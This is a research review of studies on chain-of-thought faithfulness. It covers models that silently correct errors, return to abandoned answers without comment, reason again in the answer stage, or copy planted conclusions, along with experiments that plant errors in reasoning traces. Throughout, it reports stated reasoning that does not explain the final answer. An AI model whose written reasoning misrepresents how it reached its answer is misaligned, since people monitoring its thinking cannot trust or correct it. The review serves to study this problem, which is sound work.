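As in the pens and notebook problem, whether a return to an earlier answer creates a mismatch depends on whether the model explains it. In an announced return, the model writes why the earlier answer stands: "But 40 counts every diagonal from both ends, so the first answer, 20, was right." If the trace stops at 40 and the reply is "20", the return is unannounced, and the text doesn't support the answer.

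Some cases fall in between. If the thinking block ends with "I'll go with 20", a judge who looks for the last conclusion will report no mismatch. But a judge who asks whether the reasoning entails the answer could reasonably disagree, because the text gives no reason to prefer 20 to 40.

*AbductionBench* (2026), a test of how well models find explanations, uses a similar distinction when it has a model judge label reasoning steps. The judge counts an unresolved contradiction when a later step contradicts an earlier claim without acknowledging it, and a backtrack when the model changes direction after recognising an error. Considering a possibility and rejecting it on the evidence counts as neither, since the model never claimed it was true. The same rule should apply to returns, so a model that lists 20, 28 and 40 as possibilities before choosing 20 should not count as returning to an abandoned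 answer.

A model can also match an earlier attempt without returning to it, because it may solve the problem again in the answer stage and get the same result. *Seeing Is Not Checking* reports that when a thinking block settled on the wrong answer and the stated answer overturned it, the answer stage typically restarted the task and answered from the image. Correct answers are particularly hard to interpret, because two correct solutions to a problem with one right answer always agree. A repeated wrong answer can be more informative. If a model abandons 437, moves on to 512, and then states 437 when the right answer is 398, it probably took 437 from the earlier attempt or made the same mistake twice.

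Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, use a broader category, the "unfaithful conclusion", which they define as a final answer that contradicts, ignores or incompletely reflects the preceding reasoning. In their minimal example, a model correctly derives *x* = 5 but then concludes that *x* = 7, so its final answer is wrong. Their observed example comes from the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations but recalled only a few when asked to summarise its attempts. A summary this poor could still accompany an answer that follows from the successful attempt.

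Lu and colleagues don't measure how often unfaithful conclusions occur, but they suggest two causes: developers don't explicitly train models to summarise their reasoning faithfully, and recent text has too much influence on the final output. The influence of recent text would make a model more likely to repeat its latest attempt, so it can't easily explain why a model would return to an early one.

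### What indirect evidence can show

No published study appears to have counted the correct answers that models take from an abandoned attempt without saying so. The closest studies count wrong statements or returns to earlier attempts within the trace, but don't check whether the final answer came from them.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, tested 28 reasoning models on 422 very easy questions. They used DeepSeek-V3 to sort correct responses by whether the thinking block contained an explicit wrong intermediate conclusion. DeepSeek-R1's correct responses almost never contained one, while those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs often did. Some responses with a wrong intermediate conclusion may have final answers that don't follow from the reasoning, but many may contain an explicit correction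 or an error that doesn't affect the answer. DeepSeek-V3 also classified only 90.5% of responses correctly in a hand check of 200, which is too inaccurate to measure a rate of one or two percent.

The same study found that models often reach the correct answer and then solve the question again, sometimes several times. So on easy questions, a final answer that matches an earlier attempt is usually normal, because the later attempts match it too. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in mathematics, where models' checks after reaching an answer rarely lead to substantial changes.

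*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting how often a model returns to an earlier attempt. Their program turns each trace into a tree, with a branch for each hypothesis, and records when the model rejects a branch or works from it again. They applied it to Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, the 24 Game and planning problems. In one pattern, "Derive-after-Prune", the model builds on a hypothesis it has already rejected.

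Traces with this pattern were less likely to end in a wrong answer than other traces of the same length on the same task (odds ratio 0.66). If 40% of comparable finished traces were wrong, about 31% of those with the pattern would be wrong. Going back to a rejected hypothesis therefore doesn't seem to hurt accuracy, and may help when the rejection was a mistake. But traces with the pattern were also more likely to run out of tokens (odds ratio 1.42), and the accuracy comparison leaves those traces out. If many of them would have ended in wrong answers, the comparison makes the pattern look better than it is. Expert reviewers also confirmed only 64% of the steps the program flagged as repetition, the group that includes this pattern.

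When Qwen3-8B abandoned a hypothesis that could still have led to a correct solution, the odds of a wrong answer hardly changed (odds ratio 1.07). Li and colleagues explain that the model usually still reaches the answer, either by another path or by returning to the abandoned hypothesis. So useful returns do happen, but these figures don't show how many are unannounced or how many supply the stated answer.

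Unannounced returns seem to be rare in ordinary outputs, at least in short responses. They are one kind of mismatch, and Ovalle and colleagues' judge found mismatches of any kind in at most about 2% of correct English answers. Unannounced returns may be more common in long mathematical traces, where a model can abandon many more attempts and later return to one.

There is some evidence that a model can reach a correct answer from a trace that ends with faulty reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models corrupted reasoning and found that they sometimes still answered correctly, even after the experimenters removed the question. The models must then have used something in the corrupted text. It could have been a correct intermediate result, as in a return, or a restatement of the problem that let the model solve it again. Experiments that rewrite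 only the end of the reasoning can help distinguish these explanations.

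## Errors corrected without comment

A language model can write a wrong step and still give the right value later. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) call a value a restoration error if it is right but does not follow from the values before it. They had GPT-3 and GPT-4 write out the steps of long multiplications, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, then compared each written value with the output of a correct algorithm. In the pens and notebook problem, the 17 in "13 + 5 = 17" is a restoration error. Writing 18 would have been a propagation error, which is a correct calculation from a wrong input.

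Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the optimisation problem. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of correct answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspected memorisation, since training data may contain the finished product more often than the intermediate sums. This explanation is only a guess for multiplication, because there are 810,000 different four-digit by two-digit problems.

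They also argued that models should rarely recover from errors in long calculations. Let *ε* be the chance that a step goes wrong when its input is right, and *c* the chance that a step comes out right when its input is wrong. If *sₙ* is the chance that the *n*th value is right, then

*sₙ* = (1 − *ε*) *sₙ₋₁* + *c* (1 − *sₙ₋₁*),

which approaches *c* / (*c* + *ε*) as the chain grows. With *ε* = 2% and *c* = 0.1%, a long chain ends on the right value less than 5% of the time. The argument assumes that a step with a wrong input can come out right only by luck. But a language model can also look back at the question and the earlier text, which could make *c* much larger. If *c* were 50%, a long chain would end on the right value 96% of the time.

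In the same year, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested whether a model relied on its written reasoning by inserting mistakes into it. One model rewrote a sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and a 175-billion-parameter model continued from there and answered. On average, the answer changed in about half of cases on a set of algebra questions, but in only about 7% on easy science questions, which the model could nearly always answer without reasoning.

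An unchanged answer could mean that the model corrected the mistake silently, corrected it openly, or ignored the text, and the test does not separate these cases. A model can also get a multiple-choice question right without correcting the mistake. In the printed example, the altered reasoning arrives at 6%, which is not an option. The model chose 4.67%, but picking the option nearest to 6% would have given the correct answer, 7.2%.

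### Altering one number

Yee and colleagues studied what models write when they recover from an error. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B arithmetic word problems from four public datasets and sampled 300 correct solutions per model and dataset. A program altered one number in each solution, usually by 1 to 3, and deleted everything after it. The same model then continued from the altered number. The researchers removed cases in which the error would not have affected the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had recovered.

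Three annotators sorted the recoveries into five types. The researchers call two of these unfaithful, because the right value appears with nothing in the text leading to it or after incoherent text. They call the other three faithful, because the model names the error, redoes the calculation, or writes the right value immediately after the wrong one. Only naming the error makes the correction explicit. In one example from the paper, the altered text gives a farm's yield as 7 tons of grapes per acre. GPT-4 writes 5 immediately after the 7 and continues with 5. The researchers count this as a faithful recovery, although the model never mentions that 7 was wrong.

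The published tables combine the three faithful types, so they show how many corrections had a visible repair, meaning any of those types, but not how many were explicit. The table below pools the four datasets.

| Model | Inserted error | Recovered | With a visible repair | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 too high | 76% | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 101 too high | 97% | 87% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 too high | 64% | 3% | 61% |
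| Claude 3 Opus | 101 too high | 89% | 2% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 too high | 49% | 4% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 too high | 89% | 16% | 73% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error, which is easier to notice. GPT-4 usually showed the correction, while the other two usually didn't.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced ten characters in the text before the error, leaving the numbers intact. They expected the typos to make the model more likely to detect mistakes. The recovery rate rose from 77% to 87% for GPT-4, from 68% to 99% for Claude 3 Opus and from 60% to 68% for Llama 3. In nearly all of Claude's recoveries, the text still showed no correction of the error.

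The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied where the error stood.

| Altered number | Recovered | With a visible repair | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number copied from earlier text | 97% | 66% | 31% |
| The first result of a calculation | 77% | 57% | 20% |
| A calculated result and its next use | 41% | 18% | 23% |

A copying error is the easiest to fix because the right number is still in the text. A wrong number that appears twice is better supported by the text, but the model may still correct part of the error. In one problem, Carmen has 100 dollars, Samantha has 25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has 50 more than Samantha. The altered text gave Samantha 123 dollars instead of 125. GPT-4 used 123 to work out that Daisy had 173, then added 100, 125 and 173 to get 398 instead of 400. It had restored Samantha's 125 without comment but kept the wrong amount for Daisy.

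### One mechanism or two

Yee and colleagues conclude that faithful and unfaithful recoveries come from distinct mechanisms. They borrow the argument from neuropsychology, where researchers infer that two abilities depend on different systems if an injury affects one and spares the other, a pattern called a dissociation. In their experiments, a change in the error or its context plays the role of the injury. For GPT-4, a larger error led to more recoveries with a visible repair and fewer without one, which looks like a clear dissociation.

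Every recovery either includes a visible repair or doesn't, so one group can shrink simply because the other grows. If a model has a single ability to recover, which succeeds at rate *r*, and it shows the repair in a share *v* of those recoveries, then the rate of visible repairs is *rv* and the rate of recoveries without one is *r*(1 − *v*). For GPT-4, increasing the error from 1 to 101 raises *r* from 76% to 97% and *v* from 73% to 90%. Recoveries without a visible repair therefore fall by about half, even though the model recovers more often. A single recovery mechanism would produce the same result if the model showed its repairs more often when the error was larger.

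The other models didn't behave like GPT-4. With the larger error, the share of recoveries that were visible in the written reasoning fell from about 5% to 2% for Claude 3 Opus and rose from 9% to 18% for Llama 3. With the corrupted characters, the share rose for GPT-4 and fell for the other two. Yee and colleagues write that factors that increased one kind of recovery decreased the other, but for Llama 3 the larger error increased both. There could still be two mechanisms that respond differently in each model, but a simpler explanation is that the models write differently, perhaps because of how their developers trained them.

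One manipulation did have the same effect on every model. When the prompt asked the model to be careful to notice and fix mistakes, the share of responses with a visible repair rose from 57% to 64% for GPT-4, from 3% to 15% for Claude 3 Opus and from 4% to 8% for Llama 3. Recoveries without a visible repair fell slightly in all three. Llama 3's total recoveries also fell slightly, so the prompt made it show more repairs but not recover more often.

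The third experiment also suggests that whether GPT-4 shows a repair depends on something besides its chance of recovering. It recovered from copying errors more often than from calculation errors, but it showed the repair in only 68% of recoveries from copying errors, compared with 74% for calculation errors. This does not establish that the model has two different ways of finding the right value.

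### The search for unprompted cases

In those experiments, the researchers introduced the errors, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues searched for restoration errors in ordinary outputs. Five models without thinking blocks, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each answered about 23,000 questions in numbered steps. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH (a larger set of competition mathematics problems), and the mathematics and physics parts of the MMLU exam.

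Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the responses in several passes. It kept those with a correct final answer, marked each step as right or wrong, and looked for mistakes that the responding model later corrected without acknowledging them. It then re-examined each suspected step individually. It ultimately flagged between 0% and 2.14% of correct responses, depending on the model and dataset. Of the 825 flags, 738 came from MATH and 19 from GSM8K.

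The researchers nevertheless found no evidence of restoration errors "other than cases of likely dataset contamination", in which the model may have seen the test questions and answers during training. They suspect memorisation because the questions are old and because Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recite details of old problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. However, the search for restoration errors included neither those models nor those problems.

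Contamination also explains only where the right value came from. A model that writes a wrong step and then recalls the right answer has still corrected the error silently, and its answer doesn't follow from the text. The result therefore weakens the claim that the model calculated the right value without writing it down more than it weakens the claim that silent corrections occur.

A bigger reason for doubt is the quality of the flags. Of the five published examples, the clearest is the one in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced 9 minutes with 21. The others are weaker:

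- GPT-4o wrote "y = 2 × y" where it meant twice the 70 bananas someone had eaten, then used the correct 140. This may be only a slip in notation.
- Llama 3.3 wrote that a javelin thrower should stand at least one foot beyond the reach of a dragon's flames. The remark is harmless and plays no part in the solution.
- DeepSeek V3 calculated a negative price for a banana and openly said it would use the absolute value, so the change was not silent.
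- Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a muddled account of how pulling weeds revives plants, but its answer follows from that account.

The DeepSeek example comes from GSM8K, where the final count for that model is zero, so the last check may have excluded it. Still, if the examples are typical, real restoration errors are much rarer than the flags. The checker may also have missed some, and the researchers think a better evaluation could find them.

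Yee and colleagues also examined 74 solutions in which GPT-4 had made its own mistakes. Seven contained calculation errors that GPT-4 carried forward. Six skipped intermediate steps, which the researchers compare to unfaithful recovery. The researchers chose these solutions for being incorrect, so the sample can't show how often GPT-4 recovers from its own mistakes.

### Why inserted errors are easier to repair

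*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* tests the same models with and without inserted errors, which allows a direct comparison. GPT-5 wrote the first few lines of a solution, ending with an arithmetic error. The researchers placed these lines at the start of the tested model's thinking block and let that model continue. A small model then checked the conclusion of the thinking block and the stated answer separately. The table shows the results on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B and three models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The last column is calculated from the runs without inserted errors.

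| Model | Inserted error: wrong thinking, right answer | Untouched run: wrong thinking, right answer | Share of wrong thinking in untouched runs that led to a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 1.9% | 11% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 0.5% | 7% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 0.5% | 9% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the second and third columns cover all responses, and most untouched responses contain no error to correct. The gap in the last column is still large. When R1-32B's thinking ended on a wrong conclusion, the model still gave the right answer about one time in eleven in untouched responses and at least three times in four with an inserted error. For every model except R1-8B, the untouched figures are based on only a few problems, so mistakes by the checking model could change them considerably.

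The gap probably exists mainly because the inserted errors are ones the model would not normally make. A model that can add 3 and 4 will get 7 again whenever it redoes the sum. Its own errors tend to occur where it has misread the question or hasn't learned the method, so a second attempt is likely to fail too.

In an invented example, a model gets 10 of 9,900 easy steps wrong and 90 of 100 hard steps wrong. If it redoes those 100 wrong steps with the same chances of success, it will fix the 10 easy ones and about 9 of the hard ones, or 19% in total. If an experimenter instead alters steps that the model got right, nearly all of them will be easy, and the model will fix more than 99% by redoing them. The two rates differ because the steps differ in difficulty, even though the model is equally good at repairing errors in both cases.

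*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined 15,200 reasoning traces from four families of open models and concluded that failure to detect errors was the main obstacle to self-correction. But even when the models had the location of the error, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

Models can recover from an inserted error without having memorised the answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* used GPT-5 to rewrite the GSM8K problems with new names, settings and numbers. The three R1 models still gave the right answer after wrong thinking in 69% to 72% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 49% of cases, up from 20% on the original problems.

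### Reasoning models

Reasoning models explicitly correct some errors but still correct others without comment. The proportion varies between models and depends on how the experimenter inserts the error.

When errors were inserted into GSM8K problems, the R1 models corrected their thinking in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% of cases on the harder MATH-500 problems. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* calls these corrections explicit, but it checks only whether the thinking block reached the right conclusion. A model that wrote 3 + 4 = 6 and then used 7 without comment would also count, so the true rate of explicit correction may be lower.

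In one printed example, R1-32B answers correctly even though its thinking stays wrong. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. After the error 3 + 4 = 6 is inserted, the thinking block ends with her making 20 dollars. The answer stage then adds 3 and 4 to get 7, subtracts 7 from 16 and gives the correct answer of 18, without mentioning the 20.

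The model seems to have solved the problem again. The researchers reject that explanation because R1-32B still recovered in 67% of cases when they hid the question, and in 63% when they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". But in this example the thinking block repeats all four numbers and what they stand for, so the model could solve the problem again even with the question hidden. The opening phrase doesn't prevent the model from recalculating either.

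Prompting the model to reconsider can make some of these corrections visible. When the researchers added the word "Wait" after the inserted error, R1-32B's rate of right answers after wrong thinking fell from 74% to 30% on GSM8K, which they attribute to the model fixing more errors in the thinking block. On MATH-500, the same change raised the rate from 54% to 56%.

Open expressions of doubt are much more prominent in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026). They took 600 competition problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved, and edited each model's own reasoning at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. Some edits added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. The models nearly always recovered. In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check".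 That share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

After one false fact, an R1 model with 14 billion parameters wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right". But when the researchers inserted a correct step written by another model, the R1 model also began with "Wait", before deciding the step was right. Doubt therefore seems to be partly a reaction to unfamiliar text, which may be another reason models repair inserted errors more easily than their own.

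Surprisingly, R1 models voice much doubt here but correct little of their thinking in the GSM8K experiment. The style of the surrounding text may explain part of the difference. Von Recum and colleagues place most errors after the model's own hesitant reasoning, whereas the GSM8K experiment starts the model with a few confident lines from GPT-5. When they had another model paraphrase the reasoning while keeping its content, the share of doubtful sentences in what followed fell to about 8%, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. The harder problems here may matter too, since Qwen3-4B corrected its thinking more often on MATH-500 than on GSM8K.

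Ordinary language models, as well as reasoning models, can correct errors explicitly. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into the work of models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Every model recovered in some cases, though all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. Some ordinary models corrected the error implicitly, while others stated the correction outright, as in "the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%".

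## What happens when the end of the reasoning is rewritten

If researchers plant an error partway through a chain of thought, the model can still correct it in later steps. To leave no later steps, they can add a new conclusion at the end of the thinking block and close the block, so that the model goes straight to its answer. In the pens and notebook problem, the altered block might read: "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17. But after considering all this, I think 18 is the most appropriate answer." If the model replies 18, it has followed the added conclusion. A reply of 17 could come from the earlier sum, a new calculation in the answer stage, or a calculation the model never wrote down.

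### Six models and a planted conclusion

Xiong and colleagues ran this experiment on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and on 88 MMLU global-facts questions, which mostly test recall. Four of their six open models (R1-7B, R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B) were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The other two were QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1 (OR1). For the main results, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B generated the thinking blocks, so all six models received the same text. A second set of runs used each model's own thinking.

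The planted conclusion always named a wrong option and came in two versions. The bare version was the unsupported change of mind quoted above, followed by a sentence naming the final answer. For the argued version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short passage that continued the reasoning towards the wrong option and ended by naming it. The original conclusion stayed in the text in both versions.

Each model then answered the same altered block in two ways. In free answering, it could write an explanation before its answer. In immediate answering, it had to give the answer first. Let *k* be the planted conclusion, *a* the model's free answer and *a*₀ its immediate answer. The researchers calculated two rates:

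- consistency, the share of responses in which the answer equals *k* (calculated separately for *a* and *a*₀)
- reliance, the share of questions on which *a* = *a*₀

Reliance is meant to show whether the thinking block alone settles the answer. If it does, an extra explanation should change nothing.

The first five columns below give consistency on GPQA, and the last gives the average on MMLU. Each average combines all four conditions.

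| Model | Bare, free | Bare, immediate | Argued, free | Argued, immediate | GPQA average | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 23.1% | 76.8% | 19.7% | 39.1% | 39.7% | 78.3% |
| R1-8B | 41.5% | 71.9% | 27.2% | 33.5% | 43.5% | 57.3% |
| R1-14B | 24.3% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 60.2% | 46.4% | 64.6% |
| R1-32B | 17.4% | 40.5% | 42.8% | 62.6% | 40.8% | 81.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 17.3% | 11.7% | 21.5% | 27.7% | 19.5% | 13.4% |
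| OR1 | 14.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 53.6% | 29.9% | 49.6% |

On the science questions, every model followed the planted conclusion less than half the time on average. On the recall questions, R1-32B followed it in 81.8% of cases and QwQ in 13.4%. The rates also varied widely between conditions. For example, R1-7B's average of 39.7% on GPQA combines rates from 20% to 77%.

On GPQA, reliance ranged from 48.7% for R1-7B to 83.8% for QwQ, so writing an explanation changed between 16% and 51% of answers. QwQ also had the lowest consistency. It usually gave the same answer with or without an explanation, but that answer usually wasn't the planted one. High reliance therefore doesn't mean that a model's answer matches the conclusion of its thinking block.

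### Reasoning again in the answer stage

The most informative result is the jump from 23.1% to 76.8% in R1-7B's bare condition on GPQA. The thinking blocks were identical, and the only difference was whether the model could write something before its answer, so the text it wrote in the answer stage must have led it away from the planted conclusion.

The reliance rate supports this. In the same condition, R1-7B's free and immediate answers agreed on 41.9% of questions, so they differed on 58.1%. Consistency fell from 76.8% to 23.1%, so at least 53.7% of all answers must have moved from the planted option to another. If the two rates cover the same questions, at least 92% of the changed answers moved away from the planted option.

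In one published example, QwQ gave two different answers after the same altered thinking block, and confidently appealed to data for each. The question asks for a percentage of people from Tunisia in 2018, with the options A (24%), B (39%), C (54%) and D (69%). The altered block ends with B as the answer. When QwQ had to answer immediately, it chose B and then wrote that the other three options were inconsistent with the reported data. When it could explain first, it cited a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, wrote that 39% or higher was inconsistent with the data for Tunisia, and chose A. The example does not indicate which option is correct.

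Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can reason again in the answer stage rather than only summarise the thinking block. The length of the answer stage fits this conclusion. On GPQA, the models wrote an average of 214 to 1,104 tokens there, enough for a new solution. On MMLU, R1-14B and R1-32B wrote only 14 and 21 tokens, enough to state an answer and little else. With so few tokens, free answering was nearly the same as immediate answering, and R1-32B followed the bare conclusion at similar rates in both conditions (74.1% and 70.7%).

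The paper overstates how regular the effect is. It reports that immediate answering raised consistency everywhere except in QwQ's bare condition on GPQA. That holds for GPQA, where consistency rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but on MMLU it rose in six comparisons and fell in six.

When the answer stage does reason again, someone who reads only the thinking block misses the reasoning that decided the answer.

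### When the planted conclusion contradicts the reasoning

The main objection to this experiment is that the altered text contradicts itself. In the pens and notebook example, the planted conclusion is 18, but the earlier steps entail 17. If the test is whether the steps entail the answer, a model that ignores the planted sentence has followed its reasoning, and the mismatch occurs when a model answers 18.

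Several of the results fit this objection. On GPQA, R1-14B and the three 32-billion-parameter models followed the argued conclusion more often than the bare one in both answering conditions, as expected if they weighed the reasons in the text. All six models also followed planted conclusions on GPQA more often when they had written the thinking themselves, with R1-32B's average rising from 40.8% to 47.9%. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B may have written stronger arguments than the smaller models could, which would make a wrong conclusion at the end easier to reject.

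The difference between the two question sets may have a similar cause. When a model thinks through a hard science question, it often writes out a derivation, which a bare conclusion at the end contradicts. Its thinking about an obscure statistic is often a series of guesses, so one more guess at the end contradicts very little. In one of the printed MMLU examples, QwQ considers 9% and then settles on 19% as "the most plausible answer".

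The argued version only partly removes the problem. GPT-4o-mini had to defend a wrong option, so its passage must have contained a false claim or a bad inference. A model that detected the flaw could reasonably keep the original conclusion.

However, the objection can't explain why R1-7B gave different answers after the same text, because that text supports any given answer equally well whether the model answers freely or immediately. Comparing free and immediate answers therefore gives better evidence about the answer stage than any single consistency rate does.

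Xiong and colleagues also care about the last conclusion in particular because they want to know whether people can monitor or control a model through its thinking block. Someone who edits the end of the block to steer the model needs the answer to follow the edit, whether or not the edit is well supported. For that purpose, a consistency of 19.5% is a failure even if the model had good reason to disregard the new conclusion.

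QwQ's answer differed from the planted conclusion in 80.5% of its GPQA responses. The planted option was always wrong, so these responses include all the correct answers, but they can also include other wrong ones. The study does not separate the two, so 80.5% is an upper limit on how often QwQ gave a correct answer that contradicted the end of its altered thinking. The true rate could be much lower.

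### Errors planted at the start

Planting the error at the beginning of the thinking block avoids some of this conflict, because the model then writes the rest of the reasoning and the conclusion itself. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) did this to 12 open models, using 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, and the models continued from that argument.

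They then had o3 identify which answer the model's new reasoning, explanation and final answer each supported. They counted an output as consistent if each of these parts agreed with what came before or included a specific reason for departing from it. On a sample of 1,035 labels, o3 usually agreed with human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.952 for identifying the supported answer.

Han and colleagues classed 49.7% of the cases as unfaithful. This is not a mismatch rate, as the pens and notebook problem shows. Suppose the model normally answers 17, and the planted text says that 3 × 4 = 13 and the total is 18. The model could respond in at least three ways:

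- It calculates 17 in its thinking without mentioning the 13, and replies 17. The break comes early, between the planted text and the new reasoning.
- It accepts 18 in its thinking, then replies 17 without explanation. The break comes late, between the new reasoning and the answer.
- It writes that 3 × 4 is 12, not 13, corrects the total and replies 17. Nothing is inconsistent, but the case still counts as unfaithful.

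The last case fails because the definition also requires the planted text to change the model's reasoning or answer, compared with an untouched run. A model that openly rejects the error and returns to its usual answer doesn't meet that condition. The researchers report that this requirement caused fewer failures than inconsistency did, but it still makes the 49.7% figure hard to interpret.

In OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small, the break often came early, when the model replaced the planted argument without explaining what was wrong with it. The Qwen and R1 models more often broke late, with new reasoning that supported one answer and an explanation or final answer that gave another. This agrees with the finding that R1 models can reason again in the answer stage, and here the models had written the end of the thinking themselves.

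Outputs without planted text were inconsistent less often, in line with the low mismatch rates in ordinary responses. With planted text, faithfulness ranged from 24% in code and 28% in mathematics to 70% in law. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix a local error to finish a mathematical problem, whereas a legal question allows several defensible arguments. Their definition of faithfulness may exaggerate the gap, because a model that fixes the error and returns to its original answer can't count as faithful. They don't report how many of the inconsistent outputs ended in a correct answer.

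*Seeing Is Not Checking* does report this for ten open models that answer questions about images. Each thinking block began with one inserted false sentence, such as one saying that a tennis player's black shorts were blue. The 3,000 questions were split equally among photographs, charts and images of printed math problems. For each model, the analysis kept only the questions that the model answered correctly both with no added sentence and with a true one, which left 24,451 responses.

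In 2,914 of these responses, the thinking block explicitly gave the false answer. The stated answer was still correct in 742 of them (25.5%), usually after the answer stage restarted the task from the image.

These 742 cases make up 3.0% of all the responses and about 4.5% of the correct ones, based on the published accuracy rates. Both figures are minimums, since only about a third of the thinking blocks included an answer. Two model annotators applied a looser standard to a separate sample of 3,000 responses, looking for thinking that built on the false sentence, whether or not it included an answer. Each found such thinking before about 14% of the correct answers.

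The opposite change, from the correct answer in the thinking block to the false one in the final answer, happened only 22 times. At most about 5,400 thinking blocks gave the correct answer, so the rate was about 0.4% if the true number was close to that. Random slips between the thinking block and the final answer would not favour the correct answer so strongly, but a new attempt at the question would, because the researchers had kept only questions that the model could solve.

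Models differed greatly in how often they recovered at this late point. MiMo-VL-7B gave the correct answer after 44.5% of the thinking blocks that stated the false one, while ERNIE-4.5-VL did so after 3.2%. MiMo-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B together produced 469 of the 742 cases. This suggests that only some models with thinking blocks tend to solve the problem again in the answer stage.

### Copying the last line

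A model that follows a planted conclusion may have copied the last answer in the text without using the reasoning. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing digits in the end results of DeepSeek-R1's calculations while leaving the working intact. They then gave five reasoning models questions the models could already solve, each followed by the altered trace, which the prompt presented as the model's previous thought.

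In an enlarged version of the question about Janet's ducks, DeepSeek-R1 correctly found that 6,031,872 eggs remained for sale at 7 dollars each. It then gave the total as 42,225,104 dollars, which contains the altered digit, instead of the correct 42,223,104. This is the reverse of a correct answer after faulty reasoning, but it shows that a number in earlier text can replace the result of the model's own working.

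The researchers measured the effect with a rate of *D* / (2*D* − *A*), where *D* is the number of altered digits and *A* is the number of those the model adopts. The rate is easy to misread because it normally runs from 0.5, when the model adopts none of the altered digits, to 1, when it adopts all of them. In the word problems, where *D* was always 1, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67, so it adopted the altered digit in a third of cases. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1, so they adopted it every time, and o3-mini scored 0.5, so it never adopted it.

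There were only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 returned no final answer to some of them, so its score seems to be based on only three. On separate arithmetic problems, models were generally better at resisting the supplied result when more of its digits were wrong. They also often reasoned for less time than when they solved the problem unaided, sometimes over 60% less, which suggests that they checked the result only briefly.

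Putting the trace in the prompt may also have affected the results. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, moving the false sentence from the thinking block to the user's prompt raised Kimi-VL's recovery rate on photographs from 17% to 64%, but lowered Gemma 4's from 84% to 37%. Han and colleagues found that closed models often treated reasoning supplied through the conversation as the user's text. A model's response to a trace in the prompt therefore doesn't reliably show how it treats its own thinking.

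*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) measured copying more directly. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". To find which steps matter, researchers often alter the beginning, middle or end of a solution and see where accuracy falls most. But when they alter the end, they may also change the 24 to a 25. A model that copies the last line will then answer 25, and the researchers may conclude that the final calculations were especially important.

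To separate the two effects, Garcia deleted the answer line and kept the rest of the solution. Altering the last third of the solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points with the answer line in place, but the same kind of alteration lowered it by only 4 points without the line. The smaller drop came from 18 answers that became wrong and 6 that became right among 300, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. Even at 7 points, most of the 76-point drop came from the answer line.

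A second experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

In the second row, the models almost always answered correctly after faulty steps because the correct answer was on the last line. These answers don't follow from the steps, and the models needed no hidden calculation to produce them. The steps still had some influence, since correct steps raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 2% to 40% when the answer line was wrong.

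The position of the answer also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it was on the last line, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question. Copying isn't limited to unfamiliar text, since Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong last line about as often in solutions it had written itself (69%) as in solutions from the dataset (63%).

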